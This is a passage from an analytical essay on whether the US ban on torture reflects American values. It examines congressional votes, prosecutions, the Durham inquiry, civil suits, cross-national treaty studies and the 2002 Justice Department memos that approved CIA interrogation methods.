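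Americans may still have valued sobriety when they repealed Prohibition. After a decade of bootleggers and gang killings, many had concluded that a ban was a bad way to achieve it, and in the Depression the taxes and jobs from legal alcohol looked attractive. A law depends on both a value and a belief about what the law will do, so people can reject a law because experience has changed that belief, even if they still hold the value.

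Simply counting the challenges a law has survived fails more seriously as a test when applied to the Constitution's protection of slavery, which survived decades of attack. One clause counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when dividing House seats, and therefore presidential electors, among the states. Another stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and a third required the return of those who escaped. Abolitionists sent Congress so many petitions that the House refused to consider them from 1836 to 1844.

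The clauses lasted because the people they harmed had no vote. Nearly four million people were enslaved in 1860, and the three-fifths clause gave extra House seats to the states that enslaved them. Fifteen of the 33 states allowed slavery that year, enough to block an abolition amendment, which needed the approval of three-quarters of the states. The country removed the protections for slavery only after a civil war. The clauses' survival is evidence of what white men with votes would accept, but not of what enslaved people valued.

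If the torture ban survives an attack, the power of its beneficiaries can't be the reason, though it may be for Social Security. The prisoners the ban protected from the CIA were foreigners with no vote and hardly any political influence, while the Americans who thought torture would keep them safe could vote. The ban did have organized defenders, including churches and retired officers who feared for captured American soldiers, but they gained much less from it directly than pensioners gain from a pension.

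### The ban before 2005

The US Army prohibited torture more than a century before the Convention. In April 1863 President Abraham Lincoln issued the Lieber Code, which the jurist Francis Lieber had drafted as rules for the Union armies. Under the Code, military necessity could not justify torture to extract confessions. Congress never voted on the Code, and any later President could have withdrawn it.

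The Army had a clear motive to make an exception to its ban on torture during the war in the Philippines, which began in 1899. American soldiers there forced water into prisoners to make them talk. In 1902 a court-martial tried one of the officers responsible, Edwin Glenn, who pleaded military necessity. The court rejected the defense and convicted him, but only suspended him for a month and fined him 50 dollars. When the Army rewrote its rules in 1914, it kept the ban and added no exception, although Glenn's light sentence suggests that it did not value the rule very highly.

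Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton each handled the Convention between signature and ratification, and only Clinton's election changed the party in the White House. Bush could have weakened the treaty but instead dropped some of Reagan's conditions. Still, its survival over those six years was an easy test, because none of the three presidents faced an emergency in which torture looked useful, so none had much reason to abandon it.

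After 2001 officials had a motive to get rid of the torture statute, but they never asked Congress to repeal it. As with the early civil rights acts, the statute's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Justice Department had already read the statute so narrowly that the CIA could work around it.

### The vote of October 2005

The first hard test came when Congress tried to close one of these loopholes. The Bush administration held that the Convention's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment did not legally protect foreigners held outside the United States. After photographs of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq appeared in 2004, Senator John McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner of war, proposed an amendment to a military spending bill.

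The amendment, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2006* (2005), limited interrogators of prisoners held by the Defense Department to the techniques in the Army Field Manual, the Army's published guide to interrogation. It also banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody anywhere, as defined by the constitutional standard the Senate had used in 1990. Under a further clause, only a later law that specifically repealed or changed the ban on such treatment could override it. One Congress can't stop the next from repealing a law by an ordinary majority, but the clause made it harder to repeal the ban without saying so openly.

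The White House had the motive and the power to stop the amendment. It threatened a veto for months, and the Senate's Republican leader had pulled an earlier bill from the floor after one such threat, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senators aim to bar cruelty to detainees*. Senator Ted Stevens made the administration's case in the debate, arguing that terrorists train to resist known techniques and that multinational teams would keep their prisoners out of U.S. custody.

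The Senate approved the amendment by 90 votes to 9. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 249* records that 46 Republicans, 43 Democrats and an independent voted yes, and all nine opponents were Republicans. CBS News' *Senate* called the result a rare wartime rebuke to the President. Vice President Dick Cheney then asked McCain to exempt the CIA, but McCain refused. The House backed the amendment's language by 308 votes to 122 in December. Bush gave way and signed the Detainee Treatment Act, which also gave interrogators some legal protection, but he said he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief.

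The vote on McCain's amendment is much better evidence than the unrecorded vote of 1990. Senators knew what American interrogators had done, the country was at war, and most Republicans voted against a President of their own party. But McCain had told them that the amendment only put existing policy into law and should require no change in practice. A senator could therefore vote for it while believing that the CIA's methods were not cruel in the legal sense. In 2007 government lawyers concluded that six of those methods, including prolonged sleep deprivation, were still lawful.

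### The veto of March 2008

Congress next tried to apply the Army manual to the CIA through an intelligence bill. The House passed the bill by 222 votes to 199 and the Senate by 51 to 45, mostly along party lines. McCain, by then the likely Republican candidate for President, voted against it. Bush vetoed the bill on 8 March 2008, arguing that the CIA needed methods that were not in a public manual. The House voted 225 to 188 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds required.

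Bush did not try to repeal the torture statute or the 2005 ban, so in that sense both survived, but comparing the votes is more revealing. Ninety senators supported a general ban on cruelty, while only 51 supported a rule specifying which techniques the CIA could use. Many of those who voted for the first and against the second may have been sincere about opposing cruelty, but we can't tell from the 2005 vote which methods they thought the word covered.

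### The order of 2009 and the amendment of 2015

On his third day in office, Obama imposed by executive order the limits on interrogation that Bush had vetoed. Executive Order 13491 confined every agency to the Army manual when interrogating prisoners in armed conflicts, directed the CIA to close its prisons, and required the government to give the Red Cross access to detainees. The presidency had changed parties, but Obama had campaigned against the program and had no motive to relax the ban. His decision is therefore good evidence of what he valued but adds little to the evidence that the ban could survive a hostile government.

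An order also binds only until a President withdraws it. Senator Dianne Feinstein made this point in 2015, when she and McCain proposed to write the limits into law. In the debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015), she warned that government lawyers could again write opinions like those that had allowed the program. McCain argued that abuse produces bad intelligence and had stained the nation's honor. John Cornyn of Texas replied that a public manual let terrorists train against it, and that harsher techniques had helped to find Osama bin Laden. He also argued that the 2005 act's ban on cruelty made the new limits unnecessary, and did not call for its repeal.

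The Senate voted 78 to 21 for the interrogation limits, with 32 Republicans in favor. Obama signed them into law that November as part of the annual defense act. They cover the CIA but exempt the FBI and other federal law enforcement agencies.

Both votes recorded names, so we can compare them senator by senator, which the missing roll call makes impossible for 1990. Five of the nine senators who voted no in 2005 were still in office for the second vote, and all five voted no again. Five others switched from yes to no, including Lindsey Graham, who had co-sponsored the 2005 amendment. McCain moved the other way, opposing such a limit on the CIA in 2008 and later sponsoring one. These senators had not necessarily changed their minds about torture, because the 2005 amendment had left the CIA free to go beyond the manual.

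### From 2017 to late 2026

The next President, Donald Trump, had promised during the 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse", and his party controlled both houses of Congress. In January 2017 newspapers published a draft order that would have revoked Obama's and started a review of whether to reopen CIA prisons. Trump never issued it. He said he believed torture worked but would defer to his Defense Secretary, James Mattis, who disagreed.

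This is the closest parallel in the record to Madison and the Bank, although Trump gave way without changing his mind. He gave way partly because of the 2015 law, too. Revoking Obama's order would not by itself have freed the CIA to waterboard anyone, and repealing the law would have needed the votes of senators who had supported it less than two years earlier. The ban had not become a super-statute by Eskridge and Ferejohn's standard, because a candidate who attacked it could still win the presidency. Still, nobody in Congress came close to repealing it.

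The 2015 limits are probably still law in December 2026, since only another act of Congress could remove them. A President can revoke the 2009 order at any time, but the statute now imposes most of the same limits. In *9/11's Legacy of Torture*, Orpett (2026) judges that the United States still has not grappled with its legacy of torture or with the law that enabled it.

The ban on cruelty has survived two serious challenges, the veto threats of 2005 and Trump's arrival in 2017. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, an invented figure, the combined ratio is about 3.2, which would raise an observer's confidence that Americans value the ban from 50 percent to about 76 percent. Confidence should be lower for the specific limits on the CIA, because they failed in 2008 and have been law only since 2015. Prohibition still looked safe after about that long, and it was later repealed.

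## Enforcement machinery, and whether it is used

A ban can survive every attempt to repeal it and still restrain nobody if nobody enforces it. When a government makes an act a crime, that promise puts the government at risk only if prosecutors might charge its own officials.

### Penalties on paper

A torturer with a 1 percent chance of receiving a 20-year sentence faces an expected 0.2 years in prison. A 50 percent chance of a six-month sentence comes to 0.25 years. By this simple measure, the law with the much lower maximum deters more, and legislators who pass it put their own officials at greater risk.

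In *The Cost of Commitment* (2003), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway applies similar reasoning to governments that join human rights treaties. She argues that the burden of joining a weakly enforced treaty depends on how much a government would have to change and how likely it is to be made to do so. This could explain why Afghanistan, where the state regularly tortured people, ratified the Convention in 1987, while Belgium waited until the late 1990s. A government without independent courts can ratify with little risk of being made to comply, so it has less reason to hesitate than one whose judges may enforce its promises.

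The makers of a law may have been sincere even if prosecutors never use it, since everyone may have obeyed it. Observers learn much more when they know somebody broke the law, because prosecutors then had to choose whether to act. American prosecutors faced that choice over torture after 2001.

### What the United States accepted and declined

The Convention relies mainly on national courts. Articles 5 to 7 require a country that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to investigate, detain him if circumstances warrant it, and either extradite him or pass the case to its own prosecutors. This applies wherever the torture happened. The prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges as they would for any other serious crime, so the duty doesn't guarantee a trial.

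| Mechanism | United States |
|---|---|
| Make torture a crime (Article 4) | Accepted |
| Prosecute or extradite suspects (Articles 5 to 7) | Accepted |
| Send nobody to a country where they would be in danger of torture (Article 3) | Accepted, if torture is more likely than not |
| Keep statements obtained by torture out of trials (Article 15) | Accepted |
| Give victims a way to get compensation (Article 14) | Accepted for torture in territory under US jurisdiction |
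| Report regularly to the UN committee (Article 19) | Accepted |
| Let individuals complain to the committee (Article 22) | Declined |
| Let US courts apply Articles 1 to 16 directly | Declined |
| Allow regular inspections of prisons (2002 protocol) | Declined |

The torture statute implements the duties to criminalize and prosecute torture committed abroad. Prosecutors can use it against any American and any foreigner who is in the United States. It gives victims no right to sue, so the Justice Department alone decides whether to use it. The department also advises the rest of the government on what is legal. When its lawyers told the CIA in 2002 that the agency's methods were lawful, they made it very awkward for their colleagues to prosecute anyone for using those methods.

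The reporting duty is weakly enforced everywhere. Countries must report within a year of joining and then every four years to a committee of ten independent experts, whose recommendations are not binding. *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons 2015) found that, of the 147 parties in June 2011, 30 had never submitted a first report and 122 had between one and five periodic reports overdue. The first American report was nearly four years late. In 2006 the committee told the United States to hold nobody in secret prisons and to stop using waterboarding, but could not make it comply.

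Creamer and Simmons also scored reports on how openly governments admitted their failings. Democracies did better on average, particularly new ones. A self-critical report is a fairly good sign of sincerity, since it gives the government's critics material to use. The United States, by contrast, is among the governments that often fill their reports with extracts from laws and say little about what officials do.

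Inspectors can discover what a government would leave out of its report. The 2002 protocol to the Convention lets UN experts visit places of detention and requires each member to set up its own inspection body. The United States was one of only four countries to vote against it in the UN General Assembly. Heintze, who studies the protocol, asks why any government would create inspectors who can expose its own abuses. Because joining the protocol carries that risk, it is more informative than joining the Convention. But the American refusal is weak evidence of a wish to hide torture, because American governments have often objected to international supervision on matters unrelated to prisoners.

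### Three convictions in three decades

Prosecutors did not use the torture statute for its first 12 years, but have since won three key convictions under it at trial.

- **Charles Taylor Jr.** led a security unit in Liberia while his father was president. A Miami jury convicted him in 2008 of torturing people there, and a judge sentenced him to 97 years.
- **Ross Roggio** was an American building a weapons factory in Iraq's Kurdistan region. In 2015 he had Kurdish soldiers abduct an employee who had raised concerns about the project, and tortured him for weeks. A jury convicted him in 2023, and he received 70 years.
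- **Michael Sang Correa** belonged to an armed unit that served Gambia's dictator, Yahya Jammeh. A Denver jury convicted him in April 2025 of torturing suspected coup plotters in 2006. He received more than 67 years.

In December 2024 prosecutors also charged Samir Alsheikh, a former head of a prison in Damascus, under the statute.

These prison sentences show that the statute works and that American juries will convict under it. The cases also carried little political risk. Taylor's father and Jammeh had both lost power before the trials, so prosecuting their men did not endanger any important alliance. Taylor and Roggio were American citizens, but both had worked with foreign forces, and none of the defendants could claim that the Justice Department had approved his conduct.

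### The Durham inquiry

The Justice Department came closest to prosecuting people for the CIA program in an inquiry led by John Durham, a career federal prosecutor. In 2008 the Bush administration had him investigate the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. In August 2009 Eric Holder, Obama's attorney general, also asked him to review the interrogations themselves, but announced that the department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within its legal advice. Durham therefore looked mainly for methods that went beyond what the department's lawyers had approved.

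Durham decided in 2010 to bring no charges over the tapes. He reviewed the CIA's involvement with 101 prisoners and recommended full criminal investigations of two deaths, one at a CIA prison in Afghanistan and one at Abu Ghraib. In August 2012 Holder closed both cases, saying the admissible evidence would not be enough to obtain and sustain a conviction.

Holder's explanation is plausible. Witnesses were abroad or secret, much of the evidence was classified, and the CIA had destroyed tapes. But the CIA created some of these difficulties, so the lack of evidence can't count fully in the government's favor. We also can't tell from Durham's public conclusions whether he thought crimes had occurred, only that prosecutors could not expect to prove them.

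The lawyers who had approved the methods avoided punishment too. In 2009 the Justice Department's ethics office concluded that John Yoo and Jay Bybee, who had worked on the 2002 memo, had committed professional misconduct. A senior official overruled that conclusion the next year, finding that the two men had shown poor judgment rather than misconduct. The department did not refer them to their state bars for discipline.

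Two people connected with the CIA did go to prison. David Passaro, a contractor, beat an Afghan prisoner who later died, and a jury convicted him of assault in 2006. He worked at an Army base, outside the secret prison program, and used methods nobody claimed to have approved. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had talked publicly about waterboarding, pleaded guilty in 2012 to giving a reporter the name of a covert colleague.

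Prosecutors could probably still bring some cases, because federal law sets no time limit for charging torture that caused death or serious injury, or created a foreseeable risk of either. The Justice Department may therefore have to decide again whether to prosecute, given the FBI records published in November 2026.

### Protecting interrogators from the law

In the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which banned cruel treatment, Congress also created a legal defense for Americans who had interrogated suspected terrorists. The defense applies if officials had authorized the methods and judged them lawful, and if the interrogator did not know they were unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. Relying in good faith on a lawyer's advice counts in the interrogator's favor.

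The Military Commissions Act of 2006 extended that defense back to 11 September 2001. It also rewrote the War Crimes Act, which had made it a crime to violate the Geneva Conventions' rule against cruel and humiliating treatment of prisoners. The new version listed specific offenses, including torture and serious cruelty, but left out humiliating treatment that fell short of them. Congress applied this change to past conduct and barred foreigners held as enemy combatants from suing over their treatment. The Senate passed the act by 65 votes to 34.

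These laws suggest that many legislators did not want American interrogators to go to prison, even for methods the same legislators had just banned. But they also suggest that officials took the risk of prosecution seriously, because people don't need protection from a law they are certain nobody will apply. In 2002 CIA lawyers had drafted a request for the Justice Department to promise in advance not to prosecute interrogators, so the torture statute evidently worried the people it was supposed to restrain.

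The protection has limits. Congress left the torture statute in place, and an interrogator would still have to convince a court that an ordinary person could have thought waterboarding was lawful. No court has had to rule on that question.

### Civil suits and the CACI verdict

Victims can sue without a prosecutor's permission, but their cases have rarely reached trial. Courts dismissed suits by Khaled El-Masri, a German whom the CIA had held by mistake, and by five men who said a Boeing subsidiary had arranged the flights that took them to be tortured, after the government argued in both cases that a trial would expose state secrets. In 2017 two psychologists who had designed the CIA's interrogation methods settled with two former prisoners and the family of a third, who had died.

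Three Iraqis did better for a time against CACI, a Virginia company that supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib. Military investigators had found that CACI employees conspired with soldiers to "soften up" prisoners, according to a statement from the Iraqis' lawyers reposted in *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (Isenberg, 2026). Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers over the abuses and sentenced one of them, Charles Graner, to ten years. CACI's employees faced no criminal charges. The Iraqis sued in 2008 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court for some violations of international law. In November 2024, a jury awarded them $42 million.

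An appeals court upheld the verdict on 12 March 2026 but later reversed itself. On 28 August, a three-judge panel ordered the lower court to dismiss the case because a new Supreme Court ruling had limited foreigners' right to sue (*$42 Million Abu Ghraib Jury Verdict Is Overturned on Appeal*, a *New York Times* article reposted by Isenberg, 2026). Salah Al-Ejaili, one of the three plaintiffs, blamed the Supreme Court for denying them justice (Common Dreams, *After Supreme Court Ruling, 4th Circuit Tosses Verdict Against US Company*, 2026). On 30 November, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the award (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict*, 2026).

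The jury's verdict is better evidence of what Americans value than the reversal is. Jurors heard what had happened to the prisoners and held an American company responsible. The appeals court decided whether foreigners could bring such a case, a question that doesn't depend on anyone's view of torture. Still, a society that cares about people tortured by its own side could give them a clear right to sue, and Congress has not done so. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1992 covers only torturers who act for a foreign government.

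### Confessions and deportations

Judges have had more effect when the government needed something from them. In the military trial of the men accused of planning the September 11 attacks, prosecutors wanted to use statements that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the alleged mastermind, made to FBI agents after he left CIA custody. A judge threw out the statements in August 2026, and the Center for Victims of Torture's *CVT Responds as Key Evidence Derived from Torture is Excluded* describes them as derived from torture.

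Excluding the evidence punishes no torturer, but it penalizes the government for the torture by weakening its case. It applies the ban even though doing so makes it harder to convict a defendant who is among the people Americans have most reason to want convicted. A judge who only wanted to look tough on torture could have found an easier occasion.

Deportation tests the ban differently because the torture would happen later, in another country. American immigration law lets people resist deportation by showing that they would more likely than not face torture with the involvement or acquiescence of officials. The government can respond with a "diplomatic assurance", a promise from the other country not to harm the person. The Department of Homeland Security relied on such a promise when it deported a man to Mexico. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge ordered the government to take him back,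 according to Human Rights Watch's *Not Even Risk of Torture Deters Trump Administration Deportations* (2026).

A year earlier, in June 2025, the Supreme Court had sided with the government in a related dispute by suspending a lower court's order while the case continued. The order had required officials to give people notice, and a chance to say they feared torture, before sending them to countries other than their own. In both disputes, the executive branch tried to reduce what Article 3 required of it in practice without giving up the rule itself, much as officials had done after 2001 by narrowing the definition of torture.

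### Does joining the Convention go with less torture?

The American record is a single, unusual case. Political scientists and lawyers have compared many countries to find out whether governments that ratify the Convention torture less.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) uses data on 166 countries from 1960 to 1999. For torture, coders read the State Department's annual human rights reports from 1985 onward and scored each country from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant torture). The table gives the average scores. Countries that accept Article 21, an optional part of the Convention, let other governments complain about them.

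| | Had joined | Had not joined |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, all countries | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Convention, full democracies | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Article 21, all countries | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| Article 21, full democracies | 1.59 | 1.67 |

Parties to the Convention had almost the same average as other countries. Hathaway then used regression to control for wealth, population, level of democracy, the previous year's torture and other factors. Ratification was associated with slightly more torture, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once she allowed for lasting differences between individual countries. She treated all ratifications alike, whatever conditions a country had attached.

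Countries that accepted Article 21 had a much better average torture record, but they did not torture significantly less than expected once Hathaway took other differences into account. The optional provision apparently attracted governments that already tortured less. Of the 45 countries that had accepted Article 21, 42 accepted individual complaints under Article 22 in the same year. The United States accepted Article 21 but not Article 22.

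### Selection effects

Suppose that 50 hypothetical countries rarely torture, another 50 torture often, and a treaty has no effect on any of them. Forty of the countries that rarely torture join, and so do ten that torture often. Only 20 percent of members then torture often, compared with 80 percent of non-members. A researcher comparing the two groups might wrongly credit the treaty with a huge improvement. This is a selection effect, in which a difference between groups comes from who joined them.

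Researchers have to remove selection effects to measure whether treaties work, but someone inferring values should keep them, because a country's choice to join is evidence of its values. In this example, a gentle country is four times as likely to join as a harsh one, so joining is evidence of gentleness with a likelihood ratio of 4. A treaty can be a good signal of values even if it restrains no one. On Hathaway's figures, the real Convention looks like a poor signal, since countries that tortured joined about as readily as the rest. Accepting Article 21 was a better signal, although an observer could learn little from it about full democracies.

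Vreeland's *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008) compared how often governments joined the UN Convention Against Torture between 1985 and 1996. On one of its two measures of torture, dictatorships that tortured more were more likely to ratify. No dictatorship without torture ratified, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 percent a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8 percent, about 1.7 times as high.

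Chile fits Vreeland's explanation that opposition parties press dictators to join the Convention. Pinochet legalized opposition parties in 1987, signed the Convention that year and ratified it the next. Vreeland's data also show how hard torture is to measure. His two sets of scores correlated at only 0.67, although both relied heavily on the State Department's reports and used very similar definitions.

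### Do effective courts make the difference?

If treaties depend on national courts, ratification should matter more where courts can restrain the government. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* (2009), found that in an average year from 1987 to 2004, 83 percent of the countries that had ratified without reservations committed some torture. Most countries, including 78 percent of democracies, tortured someone in the year they ratified.

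Their model explains why a government might ratify the treaty and still torture. A government that doesn't ratify suffers for being a pariah. If it ratifies and tortures someone, the victim can go to court, but a lawsuit is expensive and succeeds only if the courts are effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suing costs 0.05 and a victim who wins recovers 0.2. The victim will sue only if the chance that the courts are effective is above 25 percent. Below that level, a torturing government is better off ratifying, since it avoids being a pariah and nobody will sue. Above it, ratifying exposes the government to a risk of punishment.

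Powell and Staton tested the model on about 1,100 to 1,600 country-years, depending on how they measured the courts. They estimated the chance that a government would both ratify fully and torture. When they measured courts by experts' ratings of law and order, the chance fell from 88 percent where courts were weak to 72 percent where they were strong. When they used people's willingness to keep their money in banks, which depends on trust that courts will enforce contracts, it fell from 88 to 76 percent. One of three measures of judicial independence showed a smaller fall, and the other two showed no significant change. The results were stronger for systematic torture.

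This is decent evidence that effective courts are associated with less torture. It doesn't show that ratifying the Convention reduces torture where courts are effective, because the courts might restrain governments just as well without it. The study also found little support for its prediction that governments that torture and have strong courts would stay out of the Convention.

Conrad and Ritter (2011), in *Tenure, Treaties, and Torture*, a draft of an article they published in 2013, argue that whether a treaty reduces repression also depends on the leader's job security. In their model, joining a treaty makes lawsuits more likely and encourages citizens to protest. Leaders who could easily fall from power worry most about the protests and keep repressing people. Secure leaders can tolerate protest, so they worry more about the courts. Hollyer and Rosendorff model signing as a show of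 ruthlessness and expect it to quiet the opposition, so the two accounts differ on what citizens learn when a government signs.

Conrad and Ritter used data on 161 countries from 1990 to 2004. To allow for unmeasured factors, such as political will, that could influence both joining the Convention and torturing, they estimated three equations together, one for which countries join, one for torture in members and one for torture in non-members. They found that the Convention reduced torture under secure leaders and had no effect under insecure ones. The pattern was similar for effective courts. The result is encouraging, but Conrad and Ritter acknowledge that such models are sensitive to assumptions about why countries join.

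Even good courts need evidence. Yonatan Lupu argued in *Best Evidence* (2013) that judges can enforce treaty rights to free speech or assembly fairly easily because governments violate them in public. Torture happens in secret, and the state controls the witnesses. In his data, the public freedoms improved, but protection from torture and similar abuses did not. The Durham inquiry ended over a similar lack of evidence, although US courts are strong.

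The American cases also suggest that "effective courts" is too broad a category. American courts sent Correa to prison for 67 years but would not hear El-Masri's case. In Powell and Staton's terms, a victim of the CIA faced much worse odds than a victim of Gambia's secret police, although both would have gone to American judges.

### Have torturers got worse, or have reports got better?

All of these studies depend on reports of torture, and reporting has changed. The torture section of one annual human rights report on Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001, according to a Penn State news release about political scientist Christopher Fariss's work. A country that tortured equally often in both years could easily get a worse score in 2001. Many more countries had also joined the Convention by 2001, so ratification would appear to be linked to more torture even if it had no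 effect.

Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, combined 13 measures of repression into a single score for each country and year. Eight came from monitors' annual reports or similar documents, and five from records of events such as mass killings. He calculated the scores twice, first assuming that monitors had always applied the same standard and then letting the standard become stricter. Countries' records hardly improved over the decades in the first calculation, but in the second they had improved since about 1980.

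Ratifying the Convention was associated with worse treatment of people under the constant standard but better treatment under the changing one. The two estimates clearly differed, but the positive one was only weakly significant, with a p-value just under 0.1. Fariss did not claim that the treaty had caused the improvement. Governments that respected rights might have been more likely to join, in which case ratification would be at least some evidence that a government rejects torture. His follow-up, *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship* (2017), also reports a positive relationship between ratifying human rights treaties and complying with them.

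Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that long-term trends can produce such results by accident. If treaty membership and respect for rights both rise for decades, they will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Scores also change slowly, so 20 years of data on one country contain much less information than 20 independent observations. A researcher who ignores this will find effects that don't exist.

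Constitutional bans on torture are another test, since they look like stronger commitments than treaties. In *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions*, Chilton and Versteeg (2015) compared countries from 1990 to 2010, using torture data corrected for biases in earlier measures and a method designed to reduce selection effects. They found no evidence that the bans had reduced torture by a statistically significant or meaningful amount. About 84 percent of countries have such a ban, according to their summary of the work, so having one hardly sets a country apart. They acknowledge that the data may be too poor to reveal an effect, or that bans may need more time to work.

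Hoffman and colleagues reviewed studies of treaties in many fields and found that most had fallen short of their aims, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the main feature that negotiators could change to make treaties work better, according to the summary in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*. The *Global Torture Index 2025*, from OMCT, an international coalition of anti-torture groups, suggests that some governments may be taking on more treaty obligations without carrying out basic measures against torture.

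### Whose torture does the ban cover?

Whether the American government had approved the methods predicts punishment better than whether the torturer was American. American prosecutors charged citizens, including Taylor, Roggio and the soldiers from Abu Ghraib. People who tortured for foreign forces went to prison for decades, and soldiers whose commanders disowned them received shorter sentences. Nobody faced charges for using a method that the Justice Department had declared legal. Approval doesn't explain everything, though, because Durham also brought no charges over unapproved methods.

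One interpretation is that the ban on torture expresses what Americans think of other governments and of disobedient subordinates, and was never meant to govern policy made at the top. The other is that the ban covers everyone, but courts and prosecutors find it unfair to imprison people for following official legal advice. The second interpretation is reasonable for a junior interrogator in 2002, but much less convincing for the officials who asked for the advice and the lawyers who wrote it.

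Convictions of foreign governments' torturers can't settle whether the American ban on torture truly covers the country's own leaders, because we would expect them either way. A prosecution of senior American officials could have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would prosecute its leaders 30 percent of the time if its ban truly covered them, given the secrecy and the legal obstacles, and 1 percent of the time if it covered only others. If an observer starts out 50 percent confident that the ban covers leaders, a prosecution, with a likelihood ratio of 30, would raise that confidence to about 97 percent. The absence of a prosecution has a ratio of 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, and lowers it only to about 41 percent.

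Enforcement against a government's own side is therefore very good evidence that a law is sincere, while a lack of enforcement is much weaker evidence that it is an empty promise. The American shields count somewhat further against sincerity, because legislators chose them openly, whereas a prosecutor may drop a case simply for lack of proof. But the shields date from the same period in which 90 senators voted to ban cruelty, and many of those senators apparently wanted the treatment to stop without anyone going to prison for it.

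## Official conduct as evidence, and whether an earlier law outranks it

The conduct of the officials who ran the CIA program is the best evidence for the changed-values reading, because they risked prosecution, while a senator could vote against cruelty at no personal risk. If people's acts show their values better than their words do, the treatment of prisoners in 2002 and 2003 may be better evidence of American values at the time than a treaty the country had joined in 1994.

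### Why acts can outweigh words

Economists call this reasoning revealed preference. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists infer what people want from their choices, not from what they say about themselves. On this view, the CIA program looks like good evidence. It cost well over $300 million, excluding staff, and exposed the people who ran it to a possible 20 years in prison. It was also secret, so the officials who approved waterboarding had no public audience to impress, as a senator who condemns torture in public may be trying to do.

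However, a choice reveals a value only if we know what the chooser believed. An official might have approved waterboarding because he cared little about prisoners, because he expected another attack within weeks, or because lawyers had assured him that the method did no lasting harm. To tell these reasons apart, we have to look at what officials told each other and how they carried out the program.

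### The memos of 1 August 2002

The Office of Legal Counsel in the Justice Department tells the rest of the government what the law allows. On 1 August 2002, its head, Jay Bybee, signed two memos written mainly by John Yoo, one of its lawyers. The memo for the White House, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), interpreted the torture statute.

The statute covers only "severe" pain but does not define the word. Yoo and Bybee looked for "severe pain" elsewhere in federal law and found it in health insurance statutes, which list it among the symptoms of a medical emergency. They concluded that physical torture requires pain as intense as that of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", and that mental torture requires harm that lasts for months or years.

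The Office of Professional Responsibility, the Justice Department's ethics office, studied this reasoning in its *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009). It pointed out that the insurance statutes say only that severe pain might lead a sensible person to expect serious harm without treatment, and do not define severe pain. Yoo and Bybee had also made the statutes' wording more extreme.

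| Insurance statutes | Memo |
|---|---|
| Health in "serious jeopardy" | Death |
| "Serious dysfunction" of an organ | Organ failure |
| "Serious impairment" of bodily functions | Permanent impairment |

Yoo told investigators that he was only paraphrasing. When they asked him to describe the pain of death, he said he assumed it was very painful but didn't know.

Yoo and Bybee also stretched the specific-intent requirement to excuse an interrogator who honestly but unreasonably believed he wasn't causing severe pain. They did warn that a jury would probably infer intent if an interrogator knew severe pain would result.

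The Senate's definition of torture referred to "severe" pain, where Reagan's had referred to "excruciating and agonizing" pain. The two lawyers called this change rhetorical. They had some support, because a Justice Department witness had told the Senate in 1990 that the essence of torture was excruciating and agonizing pain. But the Office of Professional Responsibility found that they had played down the reason for the change, which was that critics thought Reagan's version set the threshold too high. They also did not mention that the Senate had never adopted Reagan's version.

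Yoo and Bybee went further in the memo's final sections, arguing that the statute might be unconstitutional if it limited interrogations the President had ordered in wartime, and that an interrogator might plead necessity. The Convention rules out emergencies as an excuse, but Congress had not copied that rule into the statute, and they took the omission to mean that the defense was allowed.

These sections were late additions. On 13 July 2002 the CIA's lawyer, John Rizzo, asked for either approval of the agency's methods or a promise in advance not to prosecute. Michael Chertoff, who ran the department's criminal division, refused to make that promise. Two days later Yoo emailed a colleague that the memo would not discuss defenses or the President's war powers. The next day Yoo met the White House counsel, and he and his colleague then began writing about both. The ethics office thought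 it likely that someone at the meeting had asked for the additions, perhaps because of Chertoff's refusal. Yoo remembered adding them because the opinion seemed incomplete.

The second memo was classified and went to the CIA. In it, Bybee (2002) approved specific methods, reasoning that interrogators would not have the specific intent to cause severe pain. He accepted that waterboarding amounted to a threat of imminent death, one of the four causes in the Senate's definition of mental torture, but concluded that it would not cause the prolonged harm the definition also required. The prolonged-harm requirement, which had looked most like a hedge in 1990, thus allowed him to approve waterboarding.

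### How many prisoners, and what interrogators did

The main public account of the program is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). CIA leaders had said the program held 98 prisoners, but the agency's records showed at least 119, according to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*. The CIA held at least 26 of them wrongfully, according to The Irish Times' *US Senate Intelligence Committee torture report*. Interrogators used the approved methods on at least 39 prisoners. They waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, the program's first prisoner, 83 times and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 183 times.

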